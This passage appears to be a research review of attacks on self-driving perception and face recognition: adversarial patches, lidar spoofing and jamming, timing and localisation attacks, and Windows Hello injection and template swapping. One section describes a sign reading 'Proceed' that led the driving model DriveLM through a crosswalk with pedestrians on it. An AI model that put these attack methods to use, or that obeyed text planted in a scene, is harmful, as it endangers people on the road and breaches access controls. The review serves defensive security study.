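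False signs that move are a harder case for a car that remembers signs by location. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), simulated pedestrians carry patches that a car mistakes for stop signs. The researchers developed the patches on a small version of YOLOv5, and the attack also stopped a car that used a different model in a town absent from the training images. They counted a success only if the car reported a stop sign while it was stopping, but they acknowledge that the pedestrians themselves made it slow down. A car that clears a sign from memory after passing its position would need some rule for a sign carried alongside it. The road tests used fixed signs, so they don't show what that rule is.

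Some newer driving models can read text, so attackers can also try putting written commands on signs. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes experiments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, with DriveLM, a model that processes both images and language. A sign with the word "Proceed" made it drive through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The attack failed with black letters on neon green but worked with yellow letters on a darker green. The team used simulations and a miniature robotic car, and Ismail notes that the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet.

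## Attacks on driving sensors, fusion and timing

Besides camera images, a driving system needs accurate lidar measurements, a correct estimate of its own position, and outputs that arrive in time. An attacker can interfere with any of these, sometimes without an adversarial example.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for papers that followed an attack through to a vehicle failure, and kept 21 of 9,748. Thirteen of the 21 cover attacks on perception, seven cover attacks on end-to-end models and one covers attacks on planning. None covers attacks on localisation, which works out where the vehicle is.

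The taxonomy lists 15 of the 21 attacks as able to end in a collision. Seven can make the vehicle brake hard or stop without good reason, and three can make it ignore a stop sign or a red light. Some attacks have several effects. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, which may differ from what attackers would choose. The taxonomy also excludes attacks that jam a sensor without exploiting a deep-learning model, so it leaves out much of the research on lidar.

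### Projected people and lane lines

In one of the 21 papers, Nassi and colleagues study "phantoms", which are pictures of people or traffic signs that an attacker projects onto a flat surface or inserts into a digital billboard. The camera records the picture as part of the scene, and the detector identifies it as a person or a sign. According to the taxonomy, a phantom can make a car brake, slow down or follow a false lane. The researchers tested a Tesla Model X and a Renault Captur with a Mobileye driver-assistance unit, without access to either system's models.

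In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) measured how projected lane lines affected a small robot. The robot has one camera and a neural network that picks a point on the road to steer towards. Over ten trials, its steering value differed from the normal average by 0.274, compared with 0.018 without an attack. In a sense, the network worked correctly, because the projected lines were visible on the floor.

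A projected pedestrian has no depth, so a lidar would measure bare road where the camera image shows a person. Lidar is a weaker check on false lane lines and signs because real ones are flat too, although a map might help identify the false ones. Nguyen and colleagues, who didn't test any defences, also suggest checking whether features stay consistent from frame to frame. But their projector stayed on for the whole eight-second attack, so that check might have found nothing wrong.

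### False and missing lidar points

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the reflection. Light travels 30 m in 100 nanoseconds, so a reflection that seems to return 100 nanoseconds early makes a surface look 15 m closer. An attacker who fires pulses at the sensor can therefore add false points that may look like an obstacle, or displace a real object's points, which may hide the object.

For years, researchers tested LiDAR spoofing attacks almost entirely on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports injecting up to 200 false points into that sensor and assumes the attacker can control where they appear. Many later papers made the same assumption.

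Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars and found that the assumption understated what an attacker could do to the old unit, the VLP-16, and overstated it for the others. With better equipment, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to form the shape of a car or a person. An attacker with that much control doesn't need to find a weakness in the object detector. But they could choose the pattern of false points only on the VLP-16. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict when a false reflection should arrive. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which checks that a returning pulse is the lidar's own.

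Hiding objects was easier on the newer units. An attacker can flood the lidar with pulses without matching its timing, which scatters the measured points at random. This removed over 5,000 points from a 10 m by 10 m area, enough to hide five cars. The attack was much less effective on lidars with fingerprinting.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a moving car from the roadside at distances of up to 110 m. They also designed a new version of the removal attack for lidars with fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detector missed a pedestrian when the attacked car was travelling at 60 km/h.

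| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting, no attack | No fingerprinting, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The study gives the braking distance at this speed as 20 m, not counting reaction time. On the lidar without fingerprinting, the attack therefore hid the pedestrian almost until the car could no longer stop in time. On the lidar with fingerprinting, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time between 20 m and 30 m, with or without the attack, so the attack's 50% success rate there isn't evidence that it worked. The two lidars also used different detectors, so the table doesn't isolate how much protection fingerprinting gives. In a separate outdoor test on another lidar with fingerprinting,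 the new attack hid a parked car 12 m away 98% of the time.

These are all model-level results, because driving software didn't control the car at 60 km/h. The team also ran closed-loop tests on a small autonomous vehicle using Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car without an attack, but drove into the inflatable car under attack. In another test, it stopped for a false wall and stayed stopped throughout the attack, which might be enough to obstruct robotaxis. The vehicle travelled at no more than 5 km/h in the first test and 15 km/h in the second, and its older lidar had predictable timing.

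The vehicle found obstacles without a neural network, by grouping lidar points that were close together. Robust accuracy has no meaning for such a detector, yet the attack caused a crash. Replacing the detector with a more robust model would not help much if nearly all of the object's points were missing.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect a jammed lidar to be easy to recognise, because the points form a distinctive random pattern. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Both can be true, because the car may be able to detect the jamming without being able to tell which points to keep. It then needs a safe response, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest slowing down. The 2026 paper reconstructs the scene from the full waveform the sensor receives,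 before the lidar reduces it to points.

Attackers can target a lidar with electromagnetic interference as well as light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that this interference can disturb the circuit that receives the laser signal, the parts that steer the beam and the sensors that monitor the unit. Pulse fingerprinting may not help against it, since fingerprinting only checks the returning light.

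### When a second sensor helps

Engineers often recommend sensor fusion, which combines different kinds of sensor, as a defence against these attacks. Its effectiveness depends on whether the sensors fail together. Suppose that a car brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects a pedestrian. An attack hides the pedestrian from the lidar 96% of the time, and the camera misses 5% of pedestrians in daylight. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the pedestrian 4.8% of the time, so the camera stops most attacks. But if the camera misses 40% of pedestrians on a dark road, the figure rises to 38%. An attacker can therefore succeed more often by waiting for night, without interfering with the camera.

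A single object can also deceive both camera and lidar, because they observe the same surface. Cao, Wang and colleagues 3D-printed a traffic cone shaped to make both detectors miss it. In a simulator, Baidu's Apollo software drove into the cone. The taxonomy gives no success rate for this attack. For lidar alone, *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an object that, when placed on a car's roof, hid the car from detection 80% of the time. A shape designed for both sensors has to satisfy more constraints, and Cao, Wang and colleagues needed full knowledge of the models. Fusion therefore made the attack harder but didn't prevent the crash.

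The benefit also disappears if the fusion rule gives one sensor most of the weight, because an attacker can then hide real objects or create false ones through that sensor alone. For example, a car might give the lidar's confidence a weight of 0.7 and the camera's a weight of 0.3, and brake if the total reaches 0.5. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the lidar completely, even a camera confidence of 1 contributes only 0.3, so the car doesn't brake. If the attacker creates a false object that the lidar reports with confidence 0.8, the lidar contributes 0.56, so the car brakes for nothing.

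The camera can also be the weak point. In the simulations by Sahu and colleagues, blurring the camera images made Transfuser crash repeatedly, even though its lidar data was intact. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) similarly warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that fusion can amplify an error instead of correcting it.

Adding more lidars may not let a vehicle check one lidar's readings against another's. According to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, lidars that scan the same area interfere with one another, so each part of the scene is probably covered by only one. They regard fusion with cameras and radar as a possible mitigation, but far from sufficient at present. The crash in their own test is weak evidence that fusion is insufficient, because they describe the test vehicle as detecting obstacles by lidar and don't mention a camera to check the lidar against.

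The taxonomy concludes that fusion systems remain vulnerable. It labels ten of the 21 attacks as targeting systems with several kinds of sensor and 11 as targeting systems with one. But it assigns these labels by platform, so the ten include the stop-sign attacks by Wang and colleagues, which used parts of Apollo, although the simulated car relied on the camera alone to find the sign. The near-even split also doesn't show how hard the attacks were. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that almost every attack on a fusion system required white-box knowledge of the model, which is consistent with fusion making an attacker's job harder.

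Sensor fusion offers little protection when both sensors detect the scene correctly. DriveLM mistakenly treated the text on the "Proceed" sign as an instruction, and a lidar would only have confirmed that the sign was there. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues name DriveVLM, CarLLaVA and VLM-AD as other planning models that process language as well as images. A separate rule that rejects any path through a detected pedestrian could stop the car regardless of the sign, as long as the language model couldn't override it.

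### Correct answers that arrive too late

SlowTrack, an attack by Ma and colleagues, is designed to slow perception. It alters the camera image so that the detector reports many false objects, which the tracker must then compare with the objects it is already tracking. For example, a tracker that compares 20 detections with 20 tracked objects makes 400 comparisons. Adding 2,000 false detections raises that to about 40,000. If the tracker also starts tracking the false objects, the next frame may require about four million.

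A car keeps moving while its computer works, so any delay in processing adds to its stopping distance. According to the taxonomy, SlowTrack caused crashes 95% of the time in a simulator running Apollo. The scenarios included changing lanes with another car alongside and approaching a stop sign with another car at the junction. The attacker had to know the model and alter the image inside the car, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to an attacker at the roadside.

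A test that ignores processing time could miss this attack, because the detector may still find every real object. Limiting the number of objects would keep the tracker fast, but the system would need a rule for which ones to discard. If it kept the detections with the highest confidence, an attacker could try to displace a real car by adding false detections that score higher. Keeping the nearest objects seems safer, provided that the distances are right. The system could also set a deadline for each frame and slow the vehicle whenever perception misses it.

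### False positions and false messages

Many robots and self-driving cars estimate their position by finding where the latest lidar scan best fits a map, so false points can pull the estimate away from the true position. If 900 real points fit the correct position and 300 false points fit a position 1 m further forward, a method that minimises the squared error would place the vehicle 300/1,200 = 0.25 m too far forward.

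The size of the error depends heavily on the surroundings. In a smooth tunnel, most wall points look the same wherever the vehicle is along the tunnel. If only 30 real points, perhaps on a door frame, show how far the vehicle has travelled, the same 300 false points shift the estimate by 300/330 = 0.91 m. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable this matching is to false points and uses it to guide the attack. It also reports the first real-world spoofing of a lidar robot's position over a long drive.

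Earlier attacks often failed in city streets and furnished rooms, which offer more features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success there, using false points that move in a coordinated way over time. The paper also proposes a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with one from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion and don't depend on laser light. In the paper's tests, this detected the attack and reduced the position error. However, inertial estimates gradually drift, so any such check must tolerate some disagreement. An attacker who knows the tolerance might try to shift the estimated position slowly enough to stay within it.

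Satellite positioning and the vehicle's internal network are older targets. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues say that researchers have studied false GPS signals and false messages on the internal network extensively, and that industry practice for detecting them is relatively mature. False data can also come from other vehicles. Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider cars that share lidar data to see around obstacles. A dishonest participant can add or remove objects in the shared data, which may make the receiving car stop unexpectedly or hit something. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, because the attacker is a legitimate member of the group. The receiving car could instead check the shared data against its own sensors where their views overlap.

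### Eight attacks on one robot

Attacks on perception are hard to compare with attacks on networks because studies usually test them on different vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues tested both on the same small robot. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
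| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | +4% |
| Pixel changes, one step | 0.272 | −21% |
| Pixel changes, ten steps | 0.419 | −69% |
| Noise in the camera image | 0.196 | −1% |
| False camera image | 0.342 | −1% |
| False steering target | 0.723 | 0% |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | −75% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | −75% |

Replacing the network's output with a false steering target had the largest average effect and took almost no computing time. But results varied widely between trials (the 95% confidence interval for the false target runs from 0.226 to 1.220), so the experiment doesn't establish that this attack is stronger than the others. All the attacks except the projection assume that the attacker has already broken into the robot's software. Someone with that access can replace the output without fooling the network, so they have little reason to calculate an adversarial example.

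The pixel attacks also allowed unusually large changes to the image. Their perturbation bound corresponds to about 57 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, roughly seven times the common laboratory limit of 8. The ten-step attack increased processing time by 3,360% because the robot's own computer calculated the changes. This delay would largely disappear if the attacker did the calculation on another machine, whereas SlowTrack slows a system through what the image contains.

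Timing attacks could still be dangerous, even though delayed and dropped frames caused only small steering deviations in the study. Dropping 75% of frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second leaves about 7.5 frames a second. At that rate, a robot travelling at 2 m/s moves 27 cm between frames, but a car at 30 mph would move 1.8 m. The study also measured the steering value rather than the robot's path. If a robot keeps following an old command, that value may change little while the robot drifts off the track.

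Nguyen and colleagues created the delays in the robot's software to imitate a network attack, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it would be to cause them from outside. They suggest several defences but did not test them, including authenticated steering commands, limits on how quickly the steering may change and a rule that discards old frames. Authentication would stop a false command from another device on the network, but not one from an attacker who controls the program that signs the commands. The limit on steering changes would still apply to that attacker, but they could get around it by turning the wheel gradually.

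## Face recognition from the camera to the access decision

An attacker who has broken into a robot's software can replace its steering command without fooling the neural network, and face recognition can be bypassed in similar ways. Someone who can change which account a stored face belongs to, or talk a help desk into resetting a login, doesn't need to fool the matcher, the part of the system that compares faces. In the published attacks described below on Windows Hello, the face login in Microsoft's Windows, the matcher worked as designed and the weakness was elsewhere. These cases suggest that adversarial perturbations are not the most dangerous attacks on face recognition systems, although *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) ranks them first because they target the deep networks that recent matchers rely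 on.

### Patterned glasses

The best-known attack on a matcher uses a pair of glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned frames on glossy paper, for about 22 cents each, and attached them to real glasses. On a computer, changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 fooled the networks every time. The printed pattern had to be visible, though, because printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would have hidden such a small change. The researchers therefore allowed large changes inside the frames, which covered about 6% of the picture, and searched for smooth, printable patterns that worked on many photographs of the wearer.

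Three of the authors wore the glasses to test them on two networks whose parameters they knew, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. They avoided recognition in at least 80% of pictures, although one of them needed larger frames. Impersonation was less reliable. Each wearer tried to pass as one randomly chosen person on each network, and the six pairings worked in 100%, 100%, 88%, 88%, 16% and 16% of pictures.

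These networks output the most likely person even when their confidence was low. Sharif and colleagues then set a minimum confidence at which the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine pictures. The impersonation success rate fell to zero for the two weakest pairings and to 48% for one of the 88% pairings. This threshold, applied to the networks' output, would have stopped two of the six impersonations. Without it, an attacker with a 16% success rate and three independent tries would get in at least once with probability 41%.

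The people wearing the patterned glasses were among those the networks had been trained to recognise, so the experiment didn't show whether a stranger could get in. It also took place in a room without outside windows and included no liveness check. Someone wearing patterned glasses is alive and has a face of normal depth, so some liveness checks might accept them. But Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) note in *Red Bleed* that research on such accessories often disregards these checks, and they doubt that accessories not tested against them would pass.

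Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose network they couldn't inspect. They used only the confidence scores it returned and succeeded in all four impersonations they tried, with an average of 25 to 134 queries each. However, they drew the glasses on digital pictures and had trained the service on only ten people. They conclude that limits on queries won't always stop an attack. That is true of a cloud service that allows thousands of queries a month, but a door system that locks users out after three failed attempts would have stopped all four impersonations.

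### What the attacker has to know

In *FaceSec*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared how much an attacker gains from knowing a matcher's architecture and from knowing its training data. They built attacks on substitute networks that shared one, both or neither of these with the target, then tried them on five target networks. They added the glasses, stickers and masks to photographs digitally. The table gives the share of 100 people whom the target no longer recognised, averaged over the five networks.

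| Attack | Attacker knows neither | Training data only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Patterned glasses | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Patterned face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowing the training data hardly helped, while knowing the architecture made the glasses five times as effective. But Tong and colleagues made each of these networks by adding a final layer to a public pretrained model. A substitute with the same architecture presumably started from the same pretrained model, so the attacker also had parameters similar to the target's. The practical lesson may therefore be narrower than the paper's, namely that a company that builds its matcher on a public network should worry about attackers finding out which one.

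The networks in the table are closed-set systems, which choose among people they were trained on. Most access control needs an open-set system, which compares embeddings and must also reject strangers. Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable. When the attacker had no knowledge of the target, the attacker's glasses worked on 23% of people against the closed-set version of the VGGFace network and 79% against the open-set version. For FaceNet, another widely used network, the figures were 13% and 54%. Small pixel changes were less successful against the open-set versions, with rates of 26% compared with 40% on VGGFace and 55% compared with 83% on FaceNet. The conclusion therefore holds for wearable items on these two networks.

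A likely reason is that the attacker's task differs between the two kinds of system. In a closed-set system, the altered face has to look more like one of the 99 other people than like its owner, whereas in an open-set system its similarity to the owner only has to fall below the threshold. These results all concern people avoiding recognition, so they don't show that strangers can more easily get past a face-recognition door lock. Impersonation should be harder in an open-set system, because an impostor has to score above the threshold used to reject strangers.

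One pattern can also work for many people. When 20 people shared a mask design, it worked for more than half of them against every closed-set network, and for 91% against FaceNet. Shared glasses worked for only 8% against ArcFace18, a version of a more recent matcher. A defence that trains networks on faces with rectangular patches did little against masks, which still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks.

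### Attacks on newer matchers

Much recent work on physical attacks is also about avoiding recognition. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a grey forehead patch using only similarity scores from ArcFace. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

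FaceNet was easily confused by anything on the forehead. In a digital test on one set of photographs, a plain grey rectangle defeated FaceNet 16% of the time and ArcFace 2% of the time. A strip of someone else's forehead defeated FaceNet 68% of the time and ArcFace 6%. Much of an attack's success against FaceNet may therefore come from covering the forehead, whatever the pattern, so working better on FaceNet than on the network it was designed against is weak evidence that the attack transfers well.

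*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on a commercial face recognition camera. Five volunteers each held a phone near their mouth with a pattern on its screen. Two versions of the attack stopped the camera from identifying them correctly in 48% and 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods. At an office door, though, this attack only keeps the lock from opening for an employee, so it would be more useful to someone hiding from a search.

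Impersonation is harder to test physically, and *Adv-TGD* (2026) tests it on digital portraits, using three substitute networks to attack a fourth. Before any attack, the unaltered portraits already passed as the target person 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% of the time against one matcher. A door with a 4.3% false match rate would open for one stranger in 23. Tong and colleagues used a stricter threshold for their open-set systems, with one false acceptance in 1,000, but that is still a thousand times looser than one in a million. A success rate measured at a loose threshold is weak evidence about a lock with a strict one, which requires a much closer match. None of these three papers shows a person physically getting past a commercial access system as someone else.

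### How false matches add up

An impostor may get in without an adversarial example if the system compares their face with enough templates. Let f be the false match rate and N the number of templates. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With a false match rate f of one in a million, the chance of at least one false match rises from about 1% against 10,000 templates to 63% against a million. To bring it back to 1%, the operator would need a false match rate of one in 100 million, which would require a much stricter threshold.

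Treating face comparisons as independent is inaccurate, because some people look like many others and some like hardly anyone. The average number of false matches per stranger is f × N whether or not the comparisons are independent, so a database of a million people gives an average of one. Suppose that one stranger in ten matches ten people on average and the rest match nobody. The average is still one, but only about 10% of strangers match anyone. That is good for an operator who expects ordinary visitors, but an attacker who knows they are in that 10% gets in almost every time.

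Attackers can also make such a face artificially. A "MasterFace" is designed to match as many people as possible. Earlier versions worked on older matchers but did no better than chance on modern ones. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea by choosing a set of faces that together cover as much of the population as possible. The attacker knows nothing about the victim but pays for the same commercial recognition service that the target system uses. From the service's similarity scores, the attacker can work out how its templates lie relative to one another and find the crowded regions.

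With 5 to 30 attempts against a system whose false match rate was one in 100,000, the attack succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as an ordinary stranger would, and it cost at most $100 in fees for the service. Thirty ordinary attempts at that rate have a 0.03% chance of success, so even the largest multiple gives only 0.29%, or about one account in 350. This is a poor way to break into one particular account. But an attacker who tried 1,000 accounts would raise the chance of opening at least one from 26% to 94%, if results for different accounts are independent. To prevent this, the operator would have to detect failed attempts across accounts or stop the attacker from presenting an artificial face.

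### Phones, identity checks and watchlists

Whether a false match helps the attacker depends on what the system is for.

| Use | Compares the face with | The attacker usually wants to | The attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | The owner's template | Pass as the owner | What the camera sees, for a few attempts |
| Remote identity check | The photograph on a document | Pass as the document's holder | The device and perhaps the document |
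| Watchlist search | Every face on the list | Match nobody | Their own appearance |

If a phone's face recognition has a false match rate of one in a million and allows five attempts, a thief who finds the phone has about one chance in 200,000 of unlocking it. The rate is an average over pairs of different people, so the owner's brother may have a much better chance.

In a remote identity check, a bank or other business usually asks a new customer for a picture of an identity document and a selfie. The matcher can establish only that the two pictures show the same person. If the attacker has put their own photograph on a forged document, even a perfect matcher will report a match. The attacker also owns the phone or computer that takes the selfie, which makes an injection attack much easier than it is with a camera mounted at a door.

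Raising the match threshold helps keep impostors out of a building, but in a watchlist search it also helps wanted people avoid detection. Suppose that 50,000 people a day pass a camera that compares each of them with 10,000 faces at a false match rate of one in a million. Each passer-by has a 1% chance of a false match, which produces about 500 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold with a false match rate of one in 100 million would reduce that to about five, but a wanted person would then need less of a disguise to avoid a match.

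Someone avoiding a watchlist has to stay unrecognised in almost every frame, just as an attack that hides a stop sign has to work for most of a car's approach. ArcFace still identified the people with patches on their foreheads in about a third of frames, so a camera that raised an alarm after one confident match would probably have caught many of them. Preventing the system from detecting a face at all may work better. Sharif and colleagues altered digital images so that an older face detector missed 19 faces out of 20, and all 20 when they added accessories such as wigs and hats. In a crowd, wearing a cap and looking down might work just as well. Avoiding detection would not help at a door, because the system opens it only for a face that it recognises.

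### In front of the camera

In a presentation attack, the matcher may well identify the face correctly. A good photograph of the owner should match the owner's template, so the system relies on the liveness check to reject it. These checks may test for movement, depth or skin texture. Some systems also use near-infrared light, which is just outside the visible range. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) report a common expectation that near-infrared matchers are harder to fool because infrared pictures of faces vary less. They developed wearable attacks to test this expectation.

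By default, Windows Hello bases its decision on an infrared camera alone. This also seemed to protect against videos, because ordinary screens don't emit infrared in a usable form. Hu and colleagues adapted a screen to show infrared video for less than $400, and Windows Hello accepted recordings of all 22 enrolled volunteers. Camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo were vulnerable. A more accurate matcher would not have stopped the attack, because the screen showed the enrolled person's face.

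The attacker needs infrared video of the victim and physical access to the victim's computer. Hu and colleagues tried to remove the need for an infrared recording by converting ordinary video into infrared, which worked 97.93% of the time. But the conversion required at least one pair of infrared and ordinary pictures of the victim, so photographs from social media would not have been enough.

Windows Hello already had a setting that stopped the attack, enhanced anti-spoofing, which checks the colour camera as well as the infrared one. The setting makes logging in slower and less reliable in dim light, and users can't keep the colour camera's privacy shutter closed. Microsoft confirmed the vulnerability and released a patch in April 2025. The matcher's robust accuracy wouldn't help a company decide whether to turn on enhanced anti-spoofing, because the same face would match either way.

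### Behind the camera

An attacker who injects images into a face recognition system doesn't need a convincing screen or mask. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) describes an injection attack on Windows Hello that researchers at the security company CyberArk carried out in 2021. They connected a device that the computer recognised as a camera and used it to send infrared images of the computer's owner. Windows accepted the images and logged the researchers in. The device sent colour pictures of a cartoon character at the same time, but these made no difference because the system used only the infrared images for its decision.

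The matcher was correct here too, but Windows trusted any compatible device that identified itself as a camera. USB devices report what they are, and the computer has no standard way to verify this. Tsarfati points out that the same trust is less dangerous with a keyboard, because an attacker with a fake keyboard still needs a password that only the owner knows, whereas anyone can see the owner's face.

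The attacker had to have physical access to the computer and obtain an infrared picture of the owner. CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used the method outside its laboratory. Microsoft released an update in July 2021 that limited Windows Hello to a list of trusted cameras. According to Tsarfati, a device could still copy the identity of a camera on the list. Microsoft also pointed to Enhanced Sign-in Security, a separate feature that protects the connection between camera and computer but needs special hardware and software that the manufacturer installs in the factory. (Despite the similar name, it isn't the anti-spoofing setting that stopped the infrared screen.)

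A better liveness check would give limited protection against this kind of attack, since the attacker can inject a recording of a live person. Asking the user to turn their head in random directions would stop an old recording, but perhaps not an artificial video that responds to instructions. Checking where the images came from is a more direct defence. A company laptop can require proof from the camera that it captured them. In a remote identity check, the attacker owns the computer, so the business must also verify that nobody has tampered with the software that confirms the camera is genuine.

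### The stored template

A correct match also leads to a wrong access decision if the system has linked the face to the wrong account. In 2025 Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David examined this link in the business version of Windows Hello, as part of a project for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Their report, *Windows Hello for Business* (Insinuator, 2025), describes a computer with two enrolled users, one of them a local administrator. After the researchers swapped the labels that connected the stored templates to the accounts, each user's face unlocked the other's account.

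Microsoft encrypts the template database, but the computer must be able to decrypt it before anyone has logged in, so everything needed to decrypt it is on the machine, where an administrator can get at it. A password or PIN avoids this problem because the system can derive an encryption key from it that nobody can calculate without the secret. A face gives a slightly different embedding every time, so Windows Hello uses the face only to decide whether to release a key it has already stored. The researchers considered protecting the templates with the computer's security chip but concluded that it would add little, because Windows would still have to obtain the templates without a secret from the user.

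In a later Insinuator post, the researchers report that an attacker can also add their own template to a victim's account. The attacker can then log in by looking at the camera, and they pass the liveness check because they are a live person in front of it.

An administrator already controls the computer, but the attack also gives them the victim's identity on the company's network. Someone with control of one shared laptop could log in as a colleague and open files that were never on that laptop. The attack is therefore most useful to a dishonest employee, or to an intruder who has taken over one machine and wants to reach others.

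The researchers did not expect Microsoft to change the design, because similar problems had gone unfixed and Enhanced Sign-in Security could already prevent the attack. Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access* adds that not all devices support that feature. Deriving the key from the face would address the cause. Methods for this exist in research, but adopting one would mean rebuilding much of the system.

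### Enrolment and account recovery

If an attacker enrols under someone else's name, the system creates a genuine template of the attacker's face and then accepts the attacker as reliably as any other user, with no need for the attacker to alter the database. This can happen if a company lets new employees enrol from home using only an emailed link. Morphing, a subtler method, blends two people's faces into one photograph. If an office accepts that photograph for an identity document, both people may be able to use the document.

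Some authorities search their existing records at enrolment to stop one person from obtaining several documents under different names. Kilany and Mahfouz give driving licences and passports as examples. An applicant seeking a second licence this way wants to avoid a match, so a threshold strict enough to prevent impersonation may make the fraud easier. An authority that uses the same matcher to prevent impersonation and to find duplicates may need a different threshold for each.

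An attacker can also bypass the face check through a fallback login or account recovery. Windows Hello accepts a PIN as well as a face, so an attacker who has watched someone type the PIN can ignore the camera. Other systems send a code to an email address or let a help desk register a new face. Suppose an impostor has one chance in a million of passing the face check and one in 500 of persuading the help desk. Reducing the first chance to one in ten million leaves the attacker's best chance at one in 500. If the operator achieves that reduction by setting a stricter threshold, security could even get worse, because more rejected users will call the help desk, and staff who handle hundreds of genuine calls may become less careful.

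Removing the fallback would lock out too many legitimate users. The operator can instead make recovery slower, notify the account's owner, or require evidence at least as strong as the original enrolment. Unlike the face check, each of these gives the real owner time to object.

### What the test standards cover

ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose second edition dates from 2023, is the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. Laboratories that follow it present a range of attack instruments, such as printed photographs, videos and masks, and record how often the liveness check accepts an attack and how often it rejects a live person. They can also test the whole system and record how often an attack both passes the liveness check and matches the victim. This last measure is the most relevant to an access decision.

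The standard requires separate error rates for each type of instrument, so a good average can't hide a serious weakness. If nine kinds of photograph never succeed and one kind of mask succeeds 40% of the time, the average is only 4% when each kind is tested equally often, but an attacker will choose the mask. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, so a "pass" depends on which limits and attacks a laboratory or certification scheme has chosen.

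The number of trials also matters. Even if none of 150 attempts with one type of mask succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence and assuming the attempts are independent. A 2% rate would be adequate for a lock that stops accepting attempts after three failures, but it is less reassuring for a bank that receives thousands of fraudulent applications a month.

Testers can also miss an attack because they don't think to try it. A laboratory could have tested Windows Hello with printed infrared photographs and ordinary screens without discovering that an adapted screen would work. The standard can also leave attacks out. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) states that its attacks are not presentation attacks as ISO/IEC 30107 defines them, so a laboratory could follow the standard exactly and never try them.

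Injection attacks need a separate test, because a system that rejects every mask can still accept images from a false camera. The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, sets out how to evaluate defences against them. Testers have to consider both how an attacker gets images into the system and what those images show, since a system might detect a crude artificial face as fake but accept a genuine recording injected the same way. The result applies only to the devices and software versions tested, and an attacker who can choose the device may choose an untested one.

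Both kinds of test could miss a swapped template, a fraudulent enrolment or a careless help desk. ISO/IEC 30107-3 explicitly excludes the security assessment of the overall system. Buyers of a face recognition system therefore have to ask who can write to the template database and what happens when a user says the camera no longer recognises them.

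## What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, with permission or on their own equipment. Criminals and protesters have other aims and budgets, and may not use the same methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that they rarely do. It says that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly guess, relying on simple tricks and knowledge of their trade, while researchers publish thousands of papers on sophisticated attacks. Several of its authors work in industry, including one at Meta, and the paper describes Meta's spam filter.

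### Evidence from phishing pages

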